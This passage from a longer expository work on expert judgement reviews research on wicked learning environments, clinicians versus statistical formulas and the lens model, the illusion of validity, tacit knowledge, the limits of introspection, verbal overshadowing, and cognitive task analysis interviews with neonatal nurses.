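The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, where feedback is missing or misleading. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines an environment as kind if the situation in which people learn something matches the situation in which they use it, apart from random variation, and wicked if the two differ systematically.

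One of their examples is a manager who selects staff with a test. She rejects everyone who scores below 10, and the people she hires get excellent mentors. If 40 of the 50 people she hires do well, she will probably conclude that the test works. But if 40 of the 50 people she rejected would have done just as well with the same mentors, the test is useless. She can't discover this because she never sees the rejected applicants at work, so hiring another 500 people the same way would only make her more confident in the test.

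An environment can also be wicked because people stop getting feedback. A manager who abandons a new process after bad early results will never learn whether the results would have improved. Hogarth and colleagues call this the "hot stove" effect. It produces lasting errors only when people are too pessimistic, because a manager who is too optimistic about a process will keep using it and discover the mistake.

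This is a different problem from weak cues. In a kind but noisy environment, people gradually learn whatever pattern exists as they see more cases, whereas in a wicked one, more cases can strengthen a false belief. The typhoid physician also shows why it can be hard to identify expert intuition by its track record. His predictions were far better than chance, but to judge his skill, someone would have had to check patients he hadn't touched.

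A learning environment can sometimes be made kinder. Hogarth and Soyer let people watch simulated results of uncertain processes one after another instead of reading a description. The participants' judgements became quite accurate on problems that people usually get wrong.

### Clinicians against formulas

The best-known evidence against expert judgement began in 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasts included whether students would succeed at college and whether patients would become violent. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

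A larger review by William Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas did better than people in 63 of them, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. People therefore did at least as well as formulas in slightly more than half of the studies, but they seldom did better, and a formula usually costs much less to use.

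In these comparisons, the formula usually has an advantage because its makers know how past cases turned out. Goldberg removed that advantage in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970). He used data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist saw 11 personality test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients, who had been diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis, and rated on an 11-step scale how likely the patient was to be psychotic.

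For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights for the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. The resulting formula was a model of the psychologist and contained no information about the true diagnoses. Even so, 25 of the 29 models agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on did. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

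The models were usually more accurate than the psychologists, but only slightly. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The best psychologist reached 0.39. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings reached 0.35, slightly better than a model of that average, so averaging many people's ratings helped more than modelling one person. The psychologists never met the patients, so the study tested only how well they could combine test scores, which is one part of a clinician's work.

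### Why a copy can beat the original

It seems odd that a formula could learn everything it knows from a person and then do better than the person. The lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, explains how. A judge can't see the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues, as if looking through a lens. Researchers use the same cues twice, once to predict the real outcomes and once to predict the judge's judgements. Both predictions are weighted sums, in which each cue is multiplied by a number that reflects its importance. The lens model equation connects them:

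r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the real outcomes.
- Re is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- Rs is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
- G is matching, the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge gives each cue about the importance it deserves.
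- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and the parts of the judgements that the weighted sums fail to predict. It is positive when the judge knows something useful that the sums leave out, such as a cue nobody recorded or a combination of cues with a special meaning.

The two square roots measure how much the weighted sums leave unpredicted in the outcomes and in the judgements.

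A model of the judge applies the same weights to every case, so its consistency is 1, the second half of the equation is zero, and its accuracy is G·Re. The model leaves out whatever extra knowledge C represents, but also the effects of tiredness, boredom and distraction.

Suppose a judge weighs the cues well (G = 0.9) in a fairly predictable environment (Re = 0.8), but is not very consistent (Rs = 0.7) and has no extra knowledge (C = 0). Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. Her model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. To do as well as her model without becoming more consistent, she would need a C of about 0.5.

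In practice C is usually much smaller. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 78 papers that measured these quantities in 259 judgement tasks.

| | Worked example | Average psychologist in Goldberg | Average in Karelaia and Hogarth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, G | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Predictability, Re | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Consistency, Rs | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
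| Extra knowledge, C | 0 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy of the judge, r | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy of the judge's model, G·Re | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The figures in the last column don't multiply out exactly because each is a separate average. They come from a working paper, and the published article, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of environments, 249 in all, drawn from 86 papers.

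The equation also shows why Goldberg's result was so close. Inconsistency lowered the average psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07, but knowledge that the model lacked raised it by nearly 0.05. Everyone did poorly mainly because the test scores did not predict the diagnoses very well. Even the best possible weighted sum of the scores would have reached only 0.46.

Consistency matters so much that the weights in a formula need not be very good. According to *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, even formulas that give every cue equal weight predict numerical outcomes better than clinicians' intuition does.

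Models of judges aren't always more accurate than the judges themselves, though. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, analysed 35 studies and found that the models were more accurate on average. But managers at insurance agencies beat their models by 0.08 when predicting which salesmen would succeed, and polygraph interpreters beat theirs by 0.06 when judging who was lying. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that experts fared better against their models than novices did.

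### What the lens model implies for the two conditions

Re roughly measures how valid the cues are, while G and Rs measure what the judge has learned to do with them. If Kahneman and Klein are right, people should use cues more skilfully in more predictable environments. Karelaia and Hogarth found such a relation in studies of real-life tasks, where Re had a correlation of 0.35 with the product of G and Rs, but they found no sign of it in laboratory studies. The field result is more relevant because professionals have years of practice, while people in experiments typically have an hour or so. However, the correlation is modest and comes from only 45 environments.

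The results on feedback fit the two conditions less well. In experiments where people had about 100 practice trials on average, accuracy rose by 0.18. People improved more when the experimenters explained how the cues related to the outcome. Telling them only the outcome did not measurably help. Professionals may still learn from outcomes, since a career gives them far more than a hundred trials. But the results suggest that beginners would learn faster if someone told them which cues matter, as researchers did for nurses in neonatal care after interviewing experienced ones.

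Karelaia and Hogarth also found that experts were no more accurate than novices, although experts were more consistent once the analysis allowed for differences between tasks. The accuracy comparison puts experts at a disadvantage because the two groups mostly took part in different studies, and the experts' tasks were less predictable.

### Confidence as a guide to accuracy

Kahneman became interested in overconfidence as a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He and a colleague watched groups of eight soldiers try to get themselves and a long log over a six-foot wall without letting anyone or the log touch it. They noted who took charge, who gave up and who lost his temper, and felt that they could plainly see each man's true nature. They then predicted how well the soldiers would do in officer training.

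Every few months the two psychologists learned how the cadets were doing. According to Kahneman, their predictions were only slightly better than blind guesses. Yet when another group arrived at the wall the next day, they felt as certain as before. Kahneman named this the illusion of validity because it resembled a visual illusion, which still looks real to people who know it is false.

His account may slightly understate how good the predictions were. The psychologists had already ruled out the candidates who seemed weakest, so they presumably got no results for the men whose performance may have been easiest to predict. But this doesn't excuse their confidence, since the only evidence they had didn't support it.

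Kahneman explains confidence as a feeling that depends on how coherent a story is and how easily it comes to mind. Thin evidence can produce a very coherent story. If three people praise a job candidate but are all repeating what the same former boss told them, the employer has heard one opinion but may feel as sure as if she had heard three. Kahneman and Klein say that people have no inner signal that distinguishes a skilled intuition from a mistaken one. In their example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at top American universities accept their first answer without checking it.

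Whole organisations can share the illusion. Kahneman once obtained eight years of results for about 25 advisers at a firm that managed money for wealthy clients. If some advisers were more skilled than others, the same people should have come out ahead year after year. He compared the rankings for every pair of years and found an average correlation of 0.01. The firm was paying bonuses for what looked like luck. This shows only that the advisers did not differ in skill, so they could all have been equally good. That seems unlikely, because Kahneman reports that at least two-thirds of investment funds do worse than the market in any given year. When he presented the result, neither the executives nor the advisers disputed it, and he is quite sure that nothing changed.

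Kahneman and Klein note, however, that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to give opinions outside their own area. They work with standard methods and clear feedback, and they suffer directly when they are wrong. Many experts can also tell when a case is unusual. A doctor who says "this doesn't fit anything I know" has noticed something about the patient, which is easier than noticing that her own intuition is faulty. An expert's doubts are therefore probably more informative than her certainty.

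### What field researchers say in reply

Researchers who study experts at work think these comparisons undervalue the experts. *Why Expertise Matters* (Klein, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2017) responds to five research communities that challenge experts' abilities or even the idea of expertise. One of these communities studies heuristics and biases.

The two sides disagree partly because they judge experts by different standards. Meehl and his successors compared experts with the best available formula. Field researchers usually compare them with others in the same job, and often ask colleagues who is best. The same clinician can be better than a beginner and worse than a formula, so both sides may be right about her. Asking colleagues is reasonable for fire captains, whose colleagues can see how far a fire spread, but it would have failed badly for the typhoid physician, who had an excellent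 reputation.

Another complaint is that researchers often score experts against a crude measure of the truth. If a medical record contains errors, a doctor who is right will sometimes be marked wrong. *Detect and Correct the Lies That Data in Medical Studies Tell* estimates that physicians' accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.53 after correction for such problems. That is a considerable difference, but the correction also improves the scores of the models of the physicians, so it doesn't reverse the comparison between physicians and models.

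The field researchers' strongest point is that a formula is available only under certain conditions. Someone has to know which cues to include, and there must be a measurable outcome, many similar past cases and fairly stable conditions. A psychiatric test with 11 scores meets these requirements much better than a burning apartment building does. Goldberg himself thought people should concentrate on discovering new cues and leave the combining to formulas. Kahneman and Klein add that studies in Meehl's tradition have not shown clinicians missing an obvious, highly valid cue. People do worse than formulas mainly when all the cues are weak, because weak patterns are hard to notice and easy to apply inconsistently.

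Laboratory tasks can also make people look less capable than they are. In one standard task, people estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease after a positive test. In *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) report that only about 4 per cent of people solve such problems when the information is given as probabilities, and about 24 per cent when it is given as counts of people. Training helps with both versions. Fenwick and colleagues argue that researchers should study the people who succeed, including mathematicians, instead of concentrating on everyone else's errors. These findings support the complaint about laboratory tasks, but the problems require calculation more than intuition, and most people fail even the easier version.

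Kahneman and Klein never agreed on how much to trust formulas, but they both liked Klein's premortem method. Before carrying out a plan, a team imagines that the plan has already failed disastrously, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. The leader reads out one reason first, and the others follow in turn. This gives people who have kept their doubts to themselves a chance to mention them, even if they can't prove that anything is wrong with the plan.

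## Why experts cannot fully explain their judgements

A doctor who says "this doesn't fit anything I know" often can't say what doesn't fit. For *Decision-making during obstetric emergencies*, Raoust, Bergström and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 Swedish doctors about emergencies in childbirth. One explained their fast decisions by saying "you just recognize the situation". Another said after many years in the job, "sometimes you can't really say" why you did one thing or another.

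Four things can keep such a doctor from explaining a judgement fully. She may be aware of her conclusion but not of the process that led to it. She may have no words for what she noticed. She may give a plausible reason that played no part in her decision. Describing the judgement may also change it. Distinguishing these problems helps because they call for different treatment. Persistent questioning, for example, may help people find missing words, but it also encourages them to make up reasons.

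### Conscious results, unconscious steps

Most people can give their mother's maiden name at once, but if asked how they remembered it, they can only say that it came to them. The psychologist George Miller used this example, which Nisbett and Wilson (1977) repeat in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, to show that people are aware of what they remember but not of how they remember it.

Like CHREST, *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) assumes that recognition leaves only its result in short-term memory. People can therefore report what they have in mind, or remember having had in mind, but not the steps of recognition, which never entered short-term memory. Simon helped develop both theories, so their agreement is not independent support.

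As people practise a skill, they become able to describe less of how they do it. Someone tying a shoelace for the first time thinks about each movement, but later does it without thinking. According to Ericsson and Simon, well-practised steps typically run about ten times faster and no longer pass through short-term memory. In a 1935 experiment by Rees and Israel, people solved a long series of anagrams without noticing that they all needed the same simple rearrangement of letters, but people did notice when the rearrangement was more complicated.

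A person who is still learning a job may therefore be able to report steps that an expert no longer can, but even an accurate report of the learner's steps may not describe how the expert works. In some experiments, people began by attending to the meaning of the material and ended up relying on regularities in how it looked.

### Polanyi on parts and wholes

Polanyi explained the difficulty by how people direct their attention. In his view, we rely on particulars while attending to the whole they form. When we recognise a face, we rely on the eyes, nose and mouth but attend to the whole face. A blind man exploring a pavement with a stick relies on the pressure against his palm but attends to the kerb at the stick's far end. We may be dimly aware of the particulars, but we know them mainly through what they contribute to the whole.

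When we focus on the parts of something, we can lose sight of the whole. Polanyi pointed out that a word becomes a meaningless noise if we repeat it several times while listening to the sound, and that a pianist who concentrates on his fingers may briefly be unable to play. *We Know More Than We Can Tell* describes an experiment in which experienced golfers putted better with a few seconds per putt than with unlimited time, whereas novices did better with more time. Perhaps the extra time let the experienced golfers think about their movements, but the experiment did not test this directly.

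Polanyi thought that even a complete list of the details an expert relies on would not give a learner the expert's understanding. A nurse might say that a baby has pale skin, a weak cry and little interest in feeding. A junior colleague could check for all three signs and still not see how they look together in a baby who is falling ill. Polanyi still thought analysis could help. A pianist who has worked on the fingering of a difficult passage can go back to the music and play it better. An explanation can help in the same way if the learner then practises putting the parts back together.

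### Which knowledge could be written down

Polanyi used the word "tacit" for both a cyclist's balance and a doctor's eye for disease. The British sociologist Harry Collins thought the difference between such cases was important. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divides tacit knowledge according to what prevents people from writing it down.

Some of what experts know is merely unsaid. In the early 1970s, Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. He found no one who had succeeded using only the published articles. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser. One important detail was the length of a connecting wire, and some scientists had got it right without realising it mattered. People also leave things unsaid to keep a secret or because they don't know what the other person needs to hear. Any piece of this knowledge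 could be written down once somebody noticed it was missing, but nobody could list everything a stranger might not know.

Collins's main example of bodily knowledge is Polanyi's cyclist. Engineers can build machines that balance by following rules, but a person who tried this would fall over before working out what to do. Collins suggests that people could ride by following instructions if gravity were so weak that the bicycle fell very slowly. So we can write down how the skill works, but a beginner can't apply the instructions fast enough to ride. Chess chunks seem to be similar. CHREST's chunks are all stored in a computer file, but nobody would become a master by reading it.

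Collins thought a third kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a community. A cyclist in traffic has to know when a driver will give way and what a glance from another cyclist means, and the answers differ between Amsterdam and Delhi and change over time. Collins argues that people learn such things only by taking part in the community, and that nobody knows how to write them down. This is his most debatable claim, since traffic laws and guides for visitors capture some of this knowledge. But readers still have to judge when a rule applies, which locals learn from each other.

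An experienced nurse probably uses all three kinds of tacit knowledge. She may never have mentioned that she watches a baby's colour during feeding, because nobody asked. She may know by touch how a healthy baby's muscles feel. She may also know how worried she has to sound before the doctors on her ward will come. Interviewers have the best chance of drawing out the first kind. The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka's claim that organisations can convert tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge is also most plausible for that kind.

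### More patterns than words

Chess masters have trouble describing the patterns they recognise because most of those patterns have no name. An educated person may know about as many words as a master knows patterns, but shares those words with others, so the number of patterns alone doesn't explain the difficulty. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson suggest that we rely heavily on posture, gaze and tone of voice when we judge other people, but have few words for these cues. When we explain why we distrusted someone, we are therefore likely to overstate how much we were influenced by what the person said.

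Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment from the 1970s that measured how much people lose when they put a rule into words. People learned to sort examples of a concept and wrote down the rule they were using. A week later, they sorted the examples again from their own descriptions. Their new sorting matched the sorting of strangers who had only read the descriptions more closely than it matched their own original sorting. They had evidently known something at the start that they did not write down. All the sortings agreed fairly well, so the loss was small. The rules averaged only about eight words, and longer descriptions might have preserved more.

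Describing a face and recognising one seem to be fairly separate abilities. In *The Face Recall and Face Recognition*, Fazlić and Deljkić (2025) tested 99 students and found that the accuracy of a witness's description did not indicate whether the witness would identify the right person. If the same is true of illness, a hospital could be wrong to judge how well nurses recognise sick babies by how well they describe them.

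### Can people learn rules they cannot state?

In the 1960s, the American psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters. The strings followed rules about which letters could come after which, but he did not mention the rules until people had finished memorising. They then had to judge whether new strings followed the same rules. They did clearly better than chance but could say very little about what the rules were. Reber called this implicit learning and concluded that they had unconsciously picked up the abstract structure of the strings. If experts learn this way, some of their knowledge was never conscious, and they could not recover it by thinking back.

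Critics doubted both that people had learned the rules and that they were unaware of what they had learned. In 1990, Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau had some people study only pairs of letters taken from the strings. These people later judged whole strings almost as well as people who had studied whole strings. Knowing which pairs are common may therefore be enough to make the judgements, and this knowledge is much simpler than the rules and much easier to report.

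In 1994, David Shanks and Mark St. John turned this into a general objection. They argued that to show learning is unconscious, researchers must ask about the information people actually used, and their test of awareness must be as sensitive as their test of performance. Someone who relies on common pairs of letters will honestly answer "I don't know" when asked about the rules. Shanks and St. John found no convincing case of unconscious learning that met both conditions.

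Ericsson and Simon had already made a similar criticism of older experiments in which an experimenter said "good" whenever a person used a certain kind of word, such as a plural noun. The person gradually used more of these words, apparently without knowing why. But when researchers asked more specific questions right after the last trial, people usually reported a connection, though sometimes they named a different rule that also produced many of the same words. Defenders of unconscious learning replied that the specific questions could have given people the idea.

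The best evidence for Reber's view comes from patients with amnesia. In 1992, Barbara Knowlton and colleagues found that these patients judged new strings about as well as other people, but were much worse at recognising the strings they had studied. This suggests the judgements draw on a separate kind of memory. Critics answer that a single, weakened memory might be good enough to tell whether a string looks familiar in general, but too poor to pick out a particular one.

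The dispute is unresolved, but both sides accept that people often use knowledge they don't mention. If the critics are right, better questions would help people report more of it.

### Reasons supplied afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson were more worried about people who do explain their judgements. In one of their studies, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by were shown four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen most of the stockings.

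The passers-by might have denied it to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson admit. But any reason based on a difference in quality had to be wrong, because there was no difference. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour usually don't observe its causes but work out a plausible one, much as they would for someone else.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by comparing people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Women read a long job application in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Outsiders who had not read the application guessed how such facts would affect the ratings.

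For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects, and the outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. For how much the readers liked her, how sympathetic they thought she was and how flexible, their reports had correlations of -0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 with the actual effects, and the outsiders did about as badly. Each correlation is very rough because it compares averages for only five facts, and averages could hide some readers who did know what had influenced them. Still, any special insight the readers had into their own thinking gave them no visible advantage over the outsiders.

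*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves making it. A shopper could correctly report that she felt each pair in turn and then chose the last, without knowing why it seemed best. The distinction is fair, but a doctor who asks a nurse why she is worried usually wants to know what caused the worry.

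Ericsson and Simon replied that how well people report their thinking depends on when and how someone asks. They recommend having people think aloud as they work, saying whatever is in their minds without explaining it. Many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed did not use this method. In one, an experimenter told people they had accepted stronger electric shocks than average and asked why. They could not have remembered the answer, because they had never compared themselves with anyone. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon prefer, people stated their rule on each trial and then put the card where they had said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

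Both sides cite an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once. When they got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Within a minute, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who remembered solving the problem in more than one step did mention it. The others had seen the solution all at once, so they may have had the hint in mind too briefly to remember it. However, Maier also gave some people a useless hint before the useful one, and they all said that the useless one had helped. Ericsson and Simon's explanation doesn't account for that mistake.

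The two positions are closer than they look. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and what they plan to do, and Ericsson and Simon accept that people can't report the steps of recognition. Ericsson and Simon also agree with the earlier psychologist Karl Duncker that a record of someone thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". A chess master who thinks aloud will therefore tell us a lot about the moves she calculates, but little about why they came to mind.

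Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that researchers constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson but had no research programme that continued their work. In an experiment they had published the year before, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on some trials he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other one.

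People noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, with about as much detail and confidence as when they explained a real choice. Some mentioned features that only the woman they had rejected had, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Unlike the executives who hired consultants to supply reasons, these people seem to have believed what they said. They had little at stake and had only just seen the faces, so we can't infer how often a nurse invents reasons for worrying about a baby she has watched all night. But if she did invent them, she might sound as sincere as when her reasons were right.

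### When describing a judgement changes it

Ericsson and Simon expected thinking aloud to slow people down slightly without changing how they think. They expected asking people for reasons to have a larger effect, because it makes them look for information they would not otherwise have considered. In one study they describe, psychologists made two rounds of clinical judgements, and some had to explain themselves during the second. Those who did took two or three times as long and seem to have changed how much weight they gave to different information. Explaining can also help. Teenagers who had to say aloud how figures were alike or different did better on a reasoning test, though they too were slower.

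The best-known evidence that describing something can make it harder to recognise comes from Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler. In 1990 they reported that people who described a bank robber's face after watching a video were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than people who had listed American states and capitals. They called this verbal overshadowing. Later studies usually found smaller effects, and *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect on a much larger scale with Schooler's help.

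Participants watched a 44-second video of a robbery, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and capitals, and later looked for him among eight faces. They also spent 20 minutes on a crossword, which the organisers had meant to put before the description but accidentally put after it. When a laboratory noticed the mistake, the organisers ran a second round in the intended order.

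| | Crossword after the description | Crossword before the description |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 31 | 22 |
| Drop in correct identifications, 2014 | 4 points | 16 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 1 to 7 points | 12 to 20 points |
| Drop in the comparable 1990 experiment | 22 points | 25 points |

So the effect is real, but its size depends greatly on timing. The two orders differ both in how long people waited before describing the robber and in how soon afterwards they saw the line-up, so we can't tell which delay matters. If the effect occurs only when the line-up immediately follows the description, it will rarely matter in police work, because police seldom hold a line-up that soon.

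It is also unclear whether describing a face weakens recognition. Among people who failed to find the robber, those who had described him were more likely to say that he wasn't there, while the others more often picked the wrong man. Describing him may just have made people more cautious, a possibility that *On the Applied Implications of the "Verbal Overshadowing Effect"* also raises. The replication can't settle this because the robber was in every line-up. Researchers also need to see how often people pick an innocent man when the robber is absent. *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia* reports that describing a face did not weaken recognition in people who can't form mental images. They may have no image for the words to interfere with, but that study could not rule out differences in caution either.

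Timothy Wilson and Schooler found that giving reasons can also change what people like. In 1991 they had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed moderately well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. Those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with the experts (0.11). Wilson and Schooler suggested that people give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words, such as how lumpy a jam is.

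The jam experiment is much weaker evidence than the tests with the robber, because it was small and a student who disagrees with experts about jam isn't necessarily wrong about what she enjoys. A later study by McMackin and Slovic supports a narrower version of the claim. Giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating the length of a coastline, which they could work out step by step.

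Learning a vocabulary for what they perceive may partly protect experts from the harm that describing it can do to recognition. In 1996, Joseph Melcher and Schooler asked people to taste a wine, describe it and then find it among others. Describing the wine harmed recognition in people who drank wine regularly but had no training. It did not harm recognition in trained experts, or in novices, who had little skill to disrupt. The harm seems greatest for people whose perception has developed further than their vocabulary, which may be true of many nurses and firefighters.

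### Judging silence and fluency

Baseball players run to the right place to catch a high ball, but few can explain how. Researchers found that they can do this by keeping their eyes on the ball and adjusting their speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. Gigerenzer points out that coaches can now teach this rule to beginners. An expert who can't explain her judgement may likewise be using something that others could discover and teach. But her inability to explain it isn't evidence that she is right, since an investor with a worthless hunch may be equally unable to explain it.

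A fluent explanation needs a different check. Nisbett and Wilson found that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers were partly right about which information they relied on, but suspected that they were just repeating what their training had taught them to use. They proposed asking such experts the same question before they saw any cases, or asking what a colleague would rely on. If those answers are as accurate as the experts' explanations of their own judgements, the explanations show no special knowledge of their own thinking. If a nurse explains her worry with a reason found in every textbook, the reason may well be true, but a junior colleague could have guessed it. The colleague may learn more if the nurse mentions something unexpected, such as how the baby holds its hands, and they both look for it in the next sick baby and in the healthy ones.

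## Interview and mapping methods for drawing out what experts notice

A nurse listing the signs of infection in newborns for a colleague probably won't mention how a sick baby holds its hands. She needs a general rule to answer, and she may never have put one into words, so she is likely to repeat what she learned in training. Interviewers do better when they ask about one particular baby, because the nurse can then remember what she saw and thought at the time. People report that more reliably than they report the causes of their judgements.

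Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study in which Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses in neonatal intensive care. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. When the researchers took them through specific incidents, the nurses described many signs, including some that had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of what doctors look for in infected adults, so someone relying on general medical knowledge might have found them reassuring.

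Feldon (2007), in *Erratum*, corrected a review that had said the interviewers urged the nurses to be as specific as possible. In the first interviews, the researchers had given no guidance about what kind of detail they wanted. Some nurses may simply not have known how much to say. If so, their knowledge was not all deeply hidden, and some of it was what Collins called unsaid knowledge.

Crandall and a colleague, Gamblian, confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and built a programme to teach new nurses the early signs of sepsis. Kahneman and Klein report that the programme spread widely through the profession. That suggests nurses found it useful, but it doesn't show whether those who took it recognised sick babies sooner.

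Cognitive task analysis is a set of methods for finding out what thinking a job requires, mostly through interviews and sometimes by watching people work. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, contrast it with the older critical incident technique, in which an interviewer reconstructs what somebody did in an incident. In cognitive task analysis, the interviewer asks about the incident mainly to learn what the person noticed and how they interpreted it.

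### The critical decision method

The most established of these methods is the critical decision method, which Klein and his colleagues published in 1989 and which closely resembles their interviews with fire officers. Laura Militello, who worked at Klein's company, used it to study how nurses recognise necrotising enterocolitis, an infection in premature babies that kills part of the bowel. The early signs are easy to mistake for an immature digestive system. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) draws on interviews with 14 nurses whose managers considered them experts and five less experienced nurses. The experts averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, and the others had one to three years there. Each interview took up to two hours.

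The interviewer first helps the nurse choose a real incident that tested her skill, because a routine one would show little of it. Militello's nurses began with a baby they had correctly suspected of having the disease. Interviewers then asked for a case they had wrongly suspected and one they had missed. Without those further requests, people would probably talk mostly about their successes.

The nurse tells the story, and the interviewer puts the events on a timeline, which makes it easier to separate what she knew at two in the morning from what the doctors discovered at noon. She and the interviewer then look for decision points, where she could have acted differently or her view of the situation changed. Militello's team found 117 such changes of view, an average of 3.8 per incident.

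At each point, the interviewer asks what the nurse saw, heard or felt, what she thought was going on, and what she expected to happen next. Her expectations indicate what would have changed her mind. Finally, the interviewer asks what a less experienced nurse would have missed, because an expert may leave out a cue that seems too obvious to mention. Her answer is a guess about other people, so it is worth checking with beginners.

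Conducting such an interview takes practice. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) describes the first step, getting someone to recall a suitable incident, as particularly hard for new interviewers. Militello and Robert Hutton developed simpler techniques for the US Navy in the 1990s. In one, the interviewer asks the expert to break a job into three to six steps and say which require difficult thinking. In another, the expert works through a simulated incident and then answers questions about it. A simulation also lets researchers give several experts the same case, and the experts don't have to remember something that happened years ago.

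Militello tested the techniques with psychology graduate students who had never done this kind of work. Twelve of them interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Some took a six-hour workshop first, while the others conducted unstructured interviews. Independent raters, who didn't know which group a student was in, judged that those who had taken the workshop obtained accurate and relevant information about the thinking involved. So beginners can learn to do useful interviews quickly. But Militello's summary doesn't report how the two groups compared, so we can't tell from it whether the techniques work better than unstructured interviews.

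### What the nurses' stories had in common

Militello's team coded every change of view in the bowel disease interviews by the cues the nurse mentioned and how worried she was, so that the material could be used for teaching. Two people coded a fifth of the material independently. Their agreement was about 0.8 for both cues and worry, but only 0.5 for the nurses' actions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

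Nursing textbooks typically listed the signs of the disease without separating early ones from late ones. The interviews suggested a more useful arrangement:

| What the nurse finds | What she typically does |
|---|---|
| One or two early bowel signs, such as a growing girth or hidden blood in the stool | Begins to suspect the disease and watches for more bowel signs and signs of infection |
| Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity | Tells a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that they can stop feeds and examine the baby |
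| Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen | Calls a doctor immediately |

No early sign means much by itself. Nurses mentioned a growing girth in 29 per cent of assessments at the lowest of four levels of worry, about 45 per cent at the two middle levels, and 19 per cent at the highest, presumably because they had more alarming signs to report. They also interpreted each sign in light of the particular baby. When something looked wrong, an experienced nurse searched the chart for a harmless explanation.

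These percentages measure how often nurses mentioned a sign, not how well it predicts the disease. Militello notes that all the early signs are likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay, even if nothing is wrong. To find out how many false alarms the table would cause, a hospital would have to apply it to every baby in the unit, including the healthy ones.

The team also found few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses. Militello suspects that the less experienced group was not inexperienced enough, since all five had been nurses for at least two years. With only five people in that group, the study could also have missed a considerable difference. Or the interview may have drawn out what any competent nurse knows, but not whatever made the managers pick out the other 14.

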